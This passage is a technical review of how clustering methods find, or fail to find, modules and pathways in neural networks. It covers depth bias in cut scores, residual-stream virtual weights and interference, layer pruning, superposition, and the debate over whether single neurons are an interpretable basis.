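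The bias also depends on the widths of the layers, because the derivation assumes equal weight between each pair of adjacent layers. In the perceptrons, the large input layer reduces the lowest n-cut of any depth cut to 0.34, from 0.4 with equal widths. The widths have the opposite effect in VGG-16, whose 13 convolutional layers widen from 64 channels to 512, so the later layers have most of the edges. If all edges had the same weight, the lowest n-cut of any depth cut would be about 0.23 instead of 0.17, and columns would have the lower n-cut if they leaked less than 11%, instead of 8.3%. If the total weight doubled from each pair of layers to the next, no depth cut could have an n-cut below a third, and the bias would stop growing with depth.

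### An early look at links between layers

The researchers used this same network for the preprint's exploratory test for links between layers, in which they ablated subclusters in pairs. Nine subclusters were important when ablated alone, and the researchers tested every pair of these from different layers.

A subcluster counted as still important after the other was removed if removing it too added more than one percentage point of damage, and if the total damage was greater than when any of 50 random sets of the same size was removed in its place. If either subcluster failed this test, the researchers inferred that information flows between the two. The links they found within a cluster were between cluster 2's units in layers 2, 3 and 4.

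The measurements don't support these links well. Here is the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

| Layers of cluster 2 | Earlier units, ablated alone | Earlier units, once the later ones were gone | Later units, ablated alone | Later units, once the earlier ones were gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 4.3 | 21.4 | 2.8 | 19.9 |

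Ablating the layer 2 units did slightly more harm once the layer 3 units were gone, when it should have done less. In all three cases the extra damage was at least as large as the original damage, so the links exist only because a subcluster failed the comparison with random sets. Cluster 2 makes up 41% to 53% of each of these layers, and removing that many random units from an already damaged network can easily do just as much harm.

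The evidence for links between different clusters is better. Ablating cluster 5's units in layer 1 caused a drop of 10.2 points. Ablating cluster 2's units in layer 2 caused a drop of 3.5 points on its own, but only a further 0.2 after cluster 5's units had been ablated. Similarly, ablating cluster 8's units in layer 3 and cluster 9's units in layer 4 caused drops of 1.3 and 1.4 points separately, but only about 1.1 together. These results would be expected if the clusters were linked in a chain, but also if they were separate parts that the network needs for the same answers, as with the two-digit columns, so the evidence is far from conclusive. But if these links are real, a pathway in this network passes through more than one cluster, and anyone who looked for it inside a single cluster would miss it.

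The researchers have since replaced the preprint with two papers, one on clusterability and one on specialization, and neither repeats this analysis.

### Scores made for layered graphs

Watanabe and colleagues recognized in 2017 that standard clustering methods don't suit layered networks. Most of these methods assume that a graph is assortative, meaning that nodes connect mostly within their own group. But units in the same layer of a neural network never connect to each other. Similarly, a bipartite graph has two kinds of node and edges only between different kinds. Watanabe and colleagues therefore adapted their method from one that works on both assortative and bipartite graphs.

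Switching from the n-cut to the modularity score Q wouldn't remove the bias towards depth. For the network with L equal layers, Q is ½ − 1/(L − 1) for the depth cut and ½ − e for the two columns, so the columns still score higher only if e is below 1/(L − 1). The bias remains because Q compares the edge weight inside each cluster with the amount expected if any two units could be connected, so connections that the network's designer put there raise the score of a block of whole layers.

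A better comparison would respect the layers. For unit i in one layer and unit j in the next, the expected weight would be

(total weight out of i × total weight into j) / (total weight between the two layers),

and for any other two units it would be zero. Network scientists use this correction for bipartite graphs, and a network without skip connections is a series of bipartite graphs, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. With the corrected score, a block of whole layers gets exactly 0, because the weight inside it is just what the formula expects. Two equal columns get ½ − e, however deep the network is. Cutting a column into shorter pieces can only lower the score as long as e is below ½. None of the studies in the first table uses this score. It would still need a shuffle baseline, because a search can find divisions that score above 0 in random networks too.

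Two other kinds of score from network science sound suitable but fit less well:

- Scores for directed acyclic graphs, in which edges never lead back to an earlier node, usually allow a connection from any node to any later one. Without skip connections, most of those connections are impossible, so a block of neighbouring layers would still get some undeserved credit.
- Scores for multilayer graphs use "layer" in a different sense. They apply when the same nodes appear in several graphs, such as people who are connected both by phone calls and by emails, and they link each node to its copies in the other graphs. A unit in layer 3 of a perceptron has no copy in layer 4.

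Q also has a resolution limit, so it can miss groups that are small compared with the whole graph. Suppose a graph has M edges of equal weight, and two groups are joined by a single edge. Merging them raises Q if the degrees in each group add up to less than √(2M). The digit perceptrons have about 40,000 edges after pruning, so the limit is about 283, the total degree of five or six typical hidden units. With a hundred times as many edges, the limit would be ten times higher. Maximizing Q could therefore merge a narrow pathway in a large network into a neighbouring group, even if the score is corrected for layers. Researchers can multiply the chance term by a number greater than 1 to find smaller groups, but they have to choose that number.

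Clustering each layer separately, as Watanabe and colleagues do, avoids depth cuts, but the result then depends on the rule for linking groups. They list four possible rules. The loosest rule links two groups if there is any connection between them, and the second requires a certain share of the possible connections. The third keeps a link from the second rule only if it is the densest available to at least one of the two groups, and the fourth only if it is the densest for both. Barring ties, the fourth rule leaves each group with at most one link to the previous layer and one to the next, so the diagram can contain only chains and isolated groups, even if every group in the network feeds several others almost equally. The linking rule of Patil and colleagues is safer because it depends on the share of each group's total connections that the link accounts for, so a group that divides its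 output evenly among several others gets no link.

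## What do residual connections do to the graph?

The weight graph has edges only between neighbouring layers. That suits perceptrons and VGG networks, but ResNets and language models have skip connections, which carry each layer's output to all the later ones. A group of units in layer 3 can feed a group in layer 20 directly, and the pathway may include no units from the layers in between.

### A running sum that every later layer reads

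A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each piece of text it reads. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back, so the next layer receives the sum of the starting values and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

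Each unit has an input vector r, which determines what it reads from the stream, and an output vector w, which determines what it writes. A unit i with activation hᵢ adds hᵢwᵢ to the stream. A later unit j takes the dot product of rⱼ with the whole stream, so unit i contributes

rⱼ · (hᵢwᵢ) = (rⱼ · wᵢ) hᵢ

to unit j's total. The number rⱼ · wᵢ does the job of an ordinary weight from i to j, although the network doesn't store it anywhere. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual weight, and there is one for every pair of units in different layers, however far apart the layers are.

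Most language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so a virtual weight is fixed only up to a factor that depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues point out that ResNets apply nonlinear functions to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads it, so multiplying the weights gives only an approximation.

A residual stream with two numbers can show how skip connections affect a chain of units. Unit A in layer 1 writes (1, 0). Unit B in layer 2 reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1). Unit C in layer 3 reads (0.6, 0.8). The virtual weights are 1 from A to B, 0.8 from B to C, and 0.6 from A to C. If A has an activation of 1, so does B, and C receives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If B is ablated, C still receives 0.6 from A, whereas without skip connections it would receive nothing.

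If C read (0, 1) instead, A would affect C only through B, and the three units would form a chain. Skip connections therefore allow chains but don't enforce them. They also make it too strict to require that a chain's modules be in successive layers. Each module must still feed mainly the next one, but the next one can be several layers later.

### A hundred billion edges

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 14,336 units of the kind clustering studies look at. Two layers have about 206 million virtual weights between them, and there are 496 pairs of layers. (Each unit also has a second input vector, which controls a gate on its output. Counting it would double the totals below.)

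| | Neighbouring layers only | All pairs of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of layers | 31 | 496 |
| Virtual weights | 6.4 billion | 102 billion |
| Possible partners of a unit in a middle layer | 28,672 | 444,416 |
| n-cut of a cut halfway through the depth | 0.06 | 1.03 |
| n-cut of two arbitrary columns | 1 | 1 |

A graph of neighbouring layers would leave out about 94% of these links.

The full graph is easier to cluster in one respect, shown in the last two rows, which assume that every included pair of layers has the same total edge weight. Cutting Llama in half by depth now severs the edges between 16 × 16 = 256 of the 496 pairs of layers, instead of at just one level, so each half leaks about 52% of its edge weight. Two arbitrary columns each leak only 50%. The bias towards blocks of neighbouring layers therefore disappears, at least if distant layers are linked as strongly as close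 ones.

### Interference between unrelated units

The full graph has a different problem, which is that even unrelated units will have small virtual weights between them. Llama's stream has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size are almost perpendicular but rarely exactly so. Their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is typically about 1/√4,096 = 1/64.

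These small weights add up. Suppose all the input and output vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, except that each unit has a hundred real partners with a virtual weight of 0.5. The real partners give each unit a total edge weight of 50. The average size of a random virtual weight is about 0.0125, so the 444,416 possible partners give it about 5,540. If a cluster contained 1% of the units in every layer and all of their real partners, 98.1% of its edge weight would still go to units outside it, compared with 99% for a random group of the same size.

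The graph exaggerates the effect of this background because it uses absolute values. If a thousand earlier units each have an activation of 1, the absolute values of their random contributions to a later unit add up to about 12.5. But the contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is usually about 0.5 in size, as much as one real partner contributes.

Training can't simply remove the interference. Suppose every unit in one layer has a single partner in a later layer, with a virtual weight of 1. The table of virtual weights between the two layers has 14,336 rows, but because everything passes through the stream, at most 4,096 of them can be independent. Linear algebra then requires the squares of all the virtual weights to add up to at least

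14,336² / 4,096 = 50,176.

The partners account for only 14,336 of this. At least 71% of the squared weight must therefore be between units that aren't partners.

However, this interference could stay within columns. Elhage and colleagues note that layers can send different information to different layers through separate subspaces of the stream. A designer could divide Llama's stream into 32 subspaces of 128 dimensions and give each one to a separate column of units. The units would interfere as much as before, but only with others in their own column. A narrow stream therefore forces units to interfere with each other, but whether this blurs the boundaries between modules depends on training.

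### Weights that mislead

Deleting the small virtual weights before clustering may not reliably remove interference. It would work very well if the vectors were random, because fewer than 20 of the 102 billion weights should be larger than 0.1 by chance. But trained vectors aren't random, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give reasons to doubt that size separates real connections from interference.

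Olah and colleagues trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. When they trained the same design twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In this simple case, a weight's size was a fairly good guide to whether it was useful. They then built a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which the useful weights and the interference overlapped in size, as they seem to in real language models. They describe the work as very preliminary, but suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to understanding how a model works from its weights.

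Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, followed this up with a trained one-layer transformer that has 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of width 256. Rewriting the model as links between pieces of text, positions, outputs and the features of a transcoder expanded it to 331 million virtual weights. The largest virtual weight from the text fragment "IN" to an output makes "utions" more likely, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse.

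They measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. For a sample of weights, they also measured whether removing each one raised or lowered the loss. Both large and small weights could be helpful or harmful, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.3 after training. Choosing which weights to remove by size raised the loss much more.

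This suggests that a graph for clustering should use effectiveness, or something like it, as the edge weight. The graph would probably still be far from sparse. Almost half of the sampled weights helped on average, which implies far more helpful virtual weights than the model has parameters. Turner and colleagues think further progress depends on finding better components to link, not better ways to filter the links. Their model has only one layer, so it can't show how interference builds up across many layers.

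### A network as a sum of paths

The idea that skip connections weaken the dependence between layers is older than the work on language models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, start from the rule that a residual block f adds its output to its input. After two blocks, the result is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

In a network with two residual blocks, the signal can skip both blocks, go through either one, or go through both, which makes four paths. Each extra block doubles the number, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. The paths have different lengths, while every path through a VGG network goes through every layer.

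To find out how much the paths depend on each other, Veit and colleagues deleted parts of trained image classifiers. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks usually made no noticeable difference, although deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image did somewhat more damage. The error rose smoothly as they deleted or reordered more blocks. They describe the damage from deleting up to ten blocks as slight, but the error was then about 20%, compared with about 6% for the complete network, so the network did use those blocks.

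They also measured which paths carry the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights during training. Most paths go through about half of the blocks, but the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with each block it passes through. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. When the researchers trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks in each batch, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

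That last result is probably the most relevant to chains. Any three particular blocks would be present together in only about 7% of the batches. A computation that needed all three would rarely have worked during training, yet the network was just as accurate. Sorting small photographs into ten classes evidently doesn't require long chains that depend on particular blocks. But a "relatively shallow" path through 5 to 17 blocks is still long enough for a chain of several steps, so the blocks don't necessarily all work alone.

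Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, make the path view more exact. They multiply each block's output by a factor λ and expand the whole stack of blocks as

R(z) = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + …,

where the second sum runs over pairs with block i before block j. In the first sum, every block acts on the original input as though the others weren't there. In the second, Fⱼ′(z) measures how block j responds to small changes in the stream, so each term is the effect of one block's output on a later block.

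A link between two modules would therefore appear in the second sum, and a chain of three would need terms of the next order. If most of the blocks' effect comes from the first sum, the blocks mostly act in parallel. Dherin and Munn also warn that the paths aren't exactly like a group of separate networks, because the paths share parameters. Damage to one block therefore affects every path through it.

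### Removing layers from language models

Language models also still work with some layers removed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers barely affected its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but made it worse at mathematics. The paper's own experiments test whether later layers use what earlier ones compute.

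Csordás, Manning and Potts skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed the later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though the second-half layers were just as important for the final prediction. They conclude that the first half gathers information and may build on earlier results, while the second half makes mostly independent adjustments to the prediction. They used only ten mathematics problems, but they recorded the largest change at any position in any problem, so even a few strong interactions would probably have shown up.

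Some layers matter for the answer but barely affect each other, so they can't be successive steps of a chain. This is the best evidence that skip connections affect how computation is organized in language models. The six "an" units in Llama-3.1-8B show the same pattern on a smaller scale, since they sit in different layers and all push the prediction the same way. Units in early layers can contribute directly to the output only because of skip connections.

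Chains are more plausible in the first half of the model. In another test, the researchers removed one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer, without letting the change spread through the layers between. This isolates the direct links between layers, and some of the strongest connected layers that weren't close together. A method that measures only the links between neighbouring layers would miss them.

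Harder tasks also depend more on individual layers. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested two models that write out their reasoning at length. Removing two or three layers from Qwen3-8B stopped extra thinking time from improving its answers to difficult mathematics and science questions, while its knowledge scores fell only gradually. Further training on 10,000 examples did not restore the ability. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer can sharply reduce performance in mathematics or coding, though the layer responsible varies between models. Performance in summarizing text was much less sensitive to layer removal.

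These results show that good scores on easy tests are weak evidence that layers are interchangeable. They don't prove that the models contain chains of modules, because small errors at each step may add up and ruin a long answer on their own.

Nearby layers also seem to work together. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 53,000 versions of language models with different groups of layers removed. Without repairs, it was best to remove layers from separate places. When a linear map replaced the missing layers, it was best to remove one continuous block, because the map could make up for the interaction among neighbours. The links between nearby layers are therefore real, but a linear map can replace much of what they do.

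### What the clustering studies left out

When Hod and colleagues clustered ResNet18, which has skip connections, they treated a unit that several layers use as an input as a separate neuron for each of those layers. This keeps the graph in layers, but the graph no longer shows that the layers share a unit. A skip connection that copies a signal unchanged has no learned weight, so the weight graph has no edge between the copies, and they can end up in different clusters.

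Filan and colleagues' graph has the same limit, so their ResNet scores are weak evidence of how clusterable the full graph of virtual weights would be. Calculating that full graph for an image network would also require approximating the nonlinear functions along the stream.

In language models, even a complete set of virtual weights would omit attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the text. An attention head reads from the stream at one position and writes to the stream at another. A unit active on the word "Burlington" can therefore affect a later unit at the end of the sentence, even if the virtual weight between them is zero. The strength of this link is

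a × rⱼ · (W_O W_V wᵢ),

where a is the attention the head pays to the earlier word, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head reads and writes. Unlike a virtual weight, the link changes with the text because a does.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads in each layer, so a unit in layer 5 can reach one in layer 20 through any of 480 heads, not counting routes that use more than one. A graph with one node per unit cannot record which position a unit was active at. Shilov and colleagues measure attribution only at the final position, so a step that takes place on an earlier word would not appear among their units.

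### Whether skip connections explain the missing chains

Skip connections can't be the whole explanation, because the perceptrons and VGG networks described earlier have none, yet their clusters usually leaked more than half of their edge weight. Patil and colleagues also looked for two separate halves in small unpruned networks without skip connections, and didn't find them. Conversely, all three ResNets that Filan and colleagues tested were more clusterable than their shuffles, though the graph they used leaves out most of the skip connections' effects.

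For deep language models, the explanation is much more convincing. Skip connections let modules bypass each other, and most layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B seem to do so. Skip connections also make any graph based on the size of virtual weights very noisy. Bypassing would make chains rarer, while noise would make existing chains harder to find, and current evidence doesn't show which effect matters more.

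A direct test would be to train matched pairs of networks with and without skip connections, but none of these studies did. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are a poor substitute because they differ in many other ways. The pairs should have the same depth, number of units and accuracy, and be shallow enough for the plain version to train well. The task should have two independent halves, such as naming two digits with separate outputs, so that columns are possible. Researchers could then ablate a group in one layer and measure the effect on groups in every later layer, a measurement that doesn't depend on how the graph is drawn. Varying the width of the stream while keeping the number of units fixed would show how much of the difference comes from interference. If only the plain networks formed columns, skip connections would be a cause, but if neither kind did, the reason would have to be something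 both designs share.

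## What happens when features are spread over shared units?

Most of the methods described so far put each unit in exactly one cluster. That works well if each unit takes part in only one computation. But a unit can take part in several, so a network can contain distinct pathways that no division of its units will reveal.

### More features than units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge in a picture or whether a noun is plural. Many units respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. A simpler arrangement would give every feature its own unit.

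Superposition has for years been the leading explanation for why features share units. A network can store more features than it has units if each feature has its own pattern of units and the patterns overlap. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition more exactly, with patterns that are nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations and features that are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a few inputs. If too many features were active at once, their patterns would be hard to tell apart.

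The same post points out that units can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose one feature raises the activation of two units, while another raises the first and lowers the second. Both units respond to both features, but with only two features and two units, a change of axes separates the features completely. In superposition, no change of axes can do this, because there are more features than axes.

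### Six features on four units

A small made-up network shows what this does to clustering. It has two layers of four units, and six features, one for each pair of units. Feature 1–2 sets units 1 and 2 to 1 and the others to 0, feature 1–3 does the same with units 1 and 3, and so on. The weight from each unit to the unit with the same number in the next layer is 3, and every other weight is 1. Each unit in the second layer has a bias of −2 and a ReLU, and a final step halves the result. When feature 1–2 is active, the second layer computes:

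| Unit | Weighted total | After the bias and ReLU | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 0 |

The feature comes out exactly as it went in, and by symmetry so do the other five. All six would still be intact after ten more layers like this one, so the network has six perfect pathways.

Now divide the units into two clusters, with units 1 and 2 of both layers in one and units 3 and 4 in the other. Features 1–2 and 3–4 each fit inside a cluster, but the division cuts the other four in half. The weights add up to 24, and 8 of that runs between the clusters, so each cluster leaks a third of its edge weight. Other divisions have the same problem:

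| Clusters (same units in both layers) | Features cut | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 1; 2, 3 and 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 1; 2; 3; 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 |

A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the first two divisions already have the lowest possible n-cut. The two smallest eigenvalues of this graph are 0 and 0.67, so no division into two clusters can have an n-cut below 0.67. Yet both divisions are wrong about at least half of the features. A leak of a third would also look fairly encouraging, since evenly spread weights would give a leak of a half.

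The weights alone can't show that there are six features. If the inputs only contained features 1–2 and 3–4, the same weights would carry two separate modules, and the two-and-two split would be correct. The activation graph differs between these cases. With two features, units 1 and 2 always rise and fall together. With six equally common features, every pair of units in a layer has the same correlation, −1/3, so the graph provides no basis for grouping any two of them.

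The problem gets worse with more units. The same rule works for any number of units, because a unit outside the active pair always receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. With 100 units per layer, there are 4,950 pairs and therefore 4,950 perfect pathways. Dividing the units into two halves cuts 2,500 of these pathways and leaks 49% of the weight, so the graph looks almost unstructured.

This works only when one feature is active at a time. If features 1–2 and 3–4 are active together, all four units are at 1, and features 1–3 and 2–4 would produce the same activations. If 1–2 and 1–3 are active together, the first layer holds 2, 1, 1 and 0, but the second layer outputs 3, 2, 2 and 1, so unit 4 has switched on even though neither feature uses it. Real networks usually have many features active at once, so their pathways would be less tidy than these. The example shows that a network can have perfect pathways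 even when no clusters are found, but it doesn't show how often real networks are like this.

### Using features as the nodes

If units are the wrong nodes, researchers can use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. In the four-unit network, the autoencoder's entry for feature 1–2 could add the activations of units 1 and 2, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. The result is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when any other feature is active instead. The new graph would have six nodes in each layer instead of four, so each feature could have its own node. Researchers can also use the features of a transcoder to see how a layer turns its input into its output.

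Multiplying the weights while ignoring the bias and the ReLU gives misleading edges between features. Feature 1–2 would have a link of 8 to itself in the next layer, a link of 6 to each of the four features that share a unit with it, and a link of 4 to feature 3–4, so only 22% of its outgoing weight would go to the correct feature. The unwanted links are like the interference in the residual stream, except that here the bias removes their effect completely. Measuring what each feature changes when it is active therefore gives six separate pathways.

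Autoencoders find features that examining single units misses. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies them to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers have studied unit by unit for years. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set and split some polysemantic units into parts with clearer meanings.

But an autoencoder is itself a trained model, and it may misrepresent the network it was trained on. It leaves part of the activations unexplained, and it can split one feature into several. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that different teams have mapped the same model and got different features. Clusters in a graph of autoencoder features could therefore come partly from the autoencoder.

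### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried changing the axes without adding any. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, but that the features don't line up with units.

The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each layer, it finds the directions along which the activations vary, drops those that hardly vary, and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then measures how strongly each direction affects the next layer and drops those with almost no effect. Finally, it rotates the remaining directions so that each should affect as few nodes in the next layer as possible. The rotated directions become the nodes of the graph. The link between two nodes measures how much the first contributes to the second as the activations go from zero to their actual values, averaged over the data.

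To find modules, Bushnaq and colleagues took logarithms of these links and used the Leiden algorithm, which searches for a division with a high modularity score Q. They tested it on small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks usually represent the numbers as waves of a few different frequencies, so a good clustering should give each frequency its own module. In one network of the five, which they describe as cherry-picked, the clusters mostly separated the three main frequencies, from just after the input to just before the output, once they had made some adjustments to the setting that controls cluster size. The other networks gave less clear results, and they concluded that the clustering didn't work reliably.

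A more striking pathway appeared in a small perceptron trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In each layer, including the input, the method found a single direction that was responsible for nearly all of the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles, and strong links joined these directions from layer to layer. Setting this feature to its average value for the true category raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This looks much more like a chain than most of the clusters in earlier sections do, and it runs through directions instead of groups of units. The evidence is imperfect, because the animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of the direction's variance, and the rest could be noise or another function.

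The method failed on language models. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the links between neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a fairly large rise. The features were hard to interpret, apart from a few that tracked a word's position in the text, and the researchers found no evidence of modules in the graph. They suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their assumption.

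This method would certainly fail under superposition, because it could never give the four-unit network more than four nodes per layer. But superposition may not be why it failed on GPT-2. The clustering step had already been unreliable on addition, where the researchers knew what to look for, so it might also have missed modules in GPT-2.

### Splitting up the weights

In the four-unit network, three features share the weight of 3 from unit 1 to its counterpart. A method that could split this weight into three parts of 1 could give each feature its own part without assigning the unit to a single feature.

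Parameter decomposition tries to do this. An early version built every component from a full set of the network's weight matrices, which made it very expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead writes each matrix W as a sum of much simpler ones:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ.

Each term is a subcomponent. It reads one direction, v, from the matrix's input and writes one direction, u, to its output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes how this works on a particular input x. Each subcomponent also has a causal importance, g, which is zero when the computation doesn't need it, and it contributes

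g × (v · x) × u

to the output. A subcomponent is therefore a small mechanism that applies only in some contexts.

The four-unit matrix can be split into six subcomponents, one for each feature. The subcomponent for feature 1–2 has a weight of 1 from units 1 and 2 to units 1 and 2, and zeros elsewhere. The other five follow the same pattern. Every unit belongs to three pairs, so the diagonal entries add up to 3. Any two units share only one pair, so the other entries add up to 1, and the total is exactly the original matrix. A division of the units could keep at most three of the features whole, but this split keeps all six. It uses more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a later version of the approach, explicitly allows.

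Even here, a feature depends on subcomponents other than its own. When feature 1–2 is active, its own subcomponent adds 2 to units 1 and 2. The other five together add 2 to every unit, which the bias of −2 cancels. Turning those five off while keeping the bias would silence the feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* treats biases as active on every input, so its method might split this matrix differently.

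A subcomponent also belongs to only one weight matrix, so finding a pathway still means joining subcomponents from different layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposes grouping subcomponents that tend to be active together, and notes that less obvious groups will need an explicit clustering algorithm. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* applies spectral clustering to this problem.

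### The case for single units

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on single units too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units a language model needs for one kind of task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much it preferred the correct form of the next verb ("have") to the wrong one ("has"). They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. If m is the preference, then

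faithfulness = (m with only the kept units − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none).

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the kept units switched off and the rest left on. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A set of about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 units came close to both values.

Earlier work had found that sets of units had to be much larger than sets of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with two changes. They used the units' own activations instead of the layer's output, which mixes many units together, and this made the sets about 100 times smaller. They also used a better estimate of each unit's effect.

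These results make it harder to argue that whole units are useless as nodes, but the links between units are much less sparse than the units themselves. Starting from the 1,000 most important units, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to get above 80% faithfulness, an average of 100 outgoing links per unit. Even a small set of units can therefore be very hard to divide into steps.

They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 units, and they hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals, which is good evidence that the group represents the middle step. (In the similar test with Burlington, the group for Vermont was missing when the parts were single units.) But people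 chose the groups' members, and the experiment measured each group's effect on the answer, not on the next group. Arora and colleagues say that circuits like this still contain too many units to interpret easily, and researchers need a principled way to cluster them.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied individual units in a Qwen language model. They conclude that units are sparse and easy to describe briefly, and that the descriptions are good enough to predict when a unit will be strongly active. They also traced the small circuits around a unit on different inputs and clustered those circuits into "modes". Some units have one mode and others have several. For example, one unit is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

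In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata says he now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, one of Tigges's co-authors, had helped make the case for superposition. A well-known unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to be unrelated features packed together. He now thinks the unit detects V shapes. In his view, most polysemantic units develop by "recursive generalization", in which a unit extends from one meaning to related ones. For example, a unit that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he treated the positive and negative sides of each unit separately. He estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

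Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, where his team had explained only 1.7% of units in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Part of the increase comes from "one main meaning" being an easier standard to meet. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the 2023 figure counted only units for which a short explanation, written by GPT-4, captured more than half of the variation in activity. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning unit too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

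Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. His explanation for InceptionV1 mainly concerns the later layers, where he thinks the network's design caused features to overflow. It doesn't obviously account for the extra curve detectors that autoencoders found in the early layers.

### One prompt and all prompts

Even if Cammarata is right, units may not divide into separate clusters. A V-shape detector has one clear meaning, but the network can use it to recognize cats, foxes and cars. If each of these has its own pathway, the detector belongs to all three. Someone trying to describe a unit cares a great deal whether its uses are related, but a clustering algorithm has to assign the unit to one cluster either way.

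The finding that each prompt uses few units doesn't show that the units form separate clusters either. In the made-up network with 100 units per layer, every input uses only two of them. But over all inputs, each unit is used with each of the other 99, so the units can't be divided into separate clusters. Arora and colleagues' set of 200 units is somewhat stronger evidence, because it works for many sentences built on the same template. To show separate clusters, though, researchers would also have to find that other tasks mostly don't use those 200 units.

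In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a unit in a language model adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, the same unit can be used for unrelated subjects on different prompts. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Its role is clear on each prompt, but a partition would have to put it with either the software units or the Bible units. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, most of which represent something related to the fact.

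The modes that Tigges and colleagues describe create the same difficulty. A mode is a group of situations in which a particular unit is active, so a unit with two modes may need to be in two clusters.

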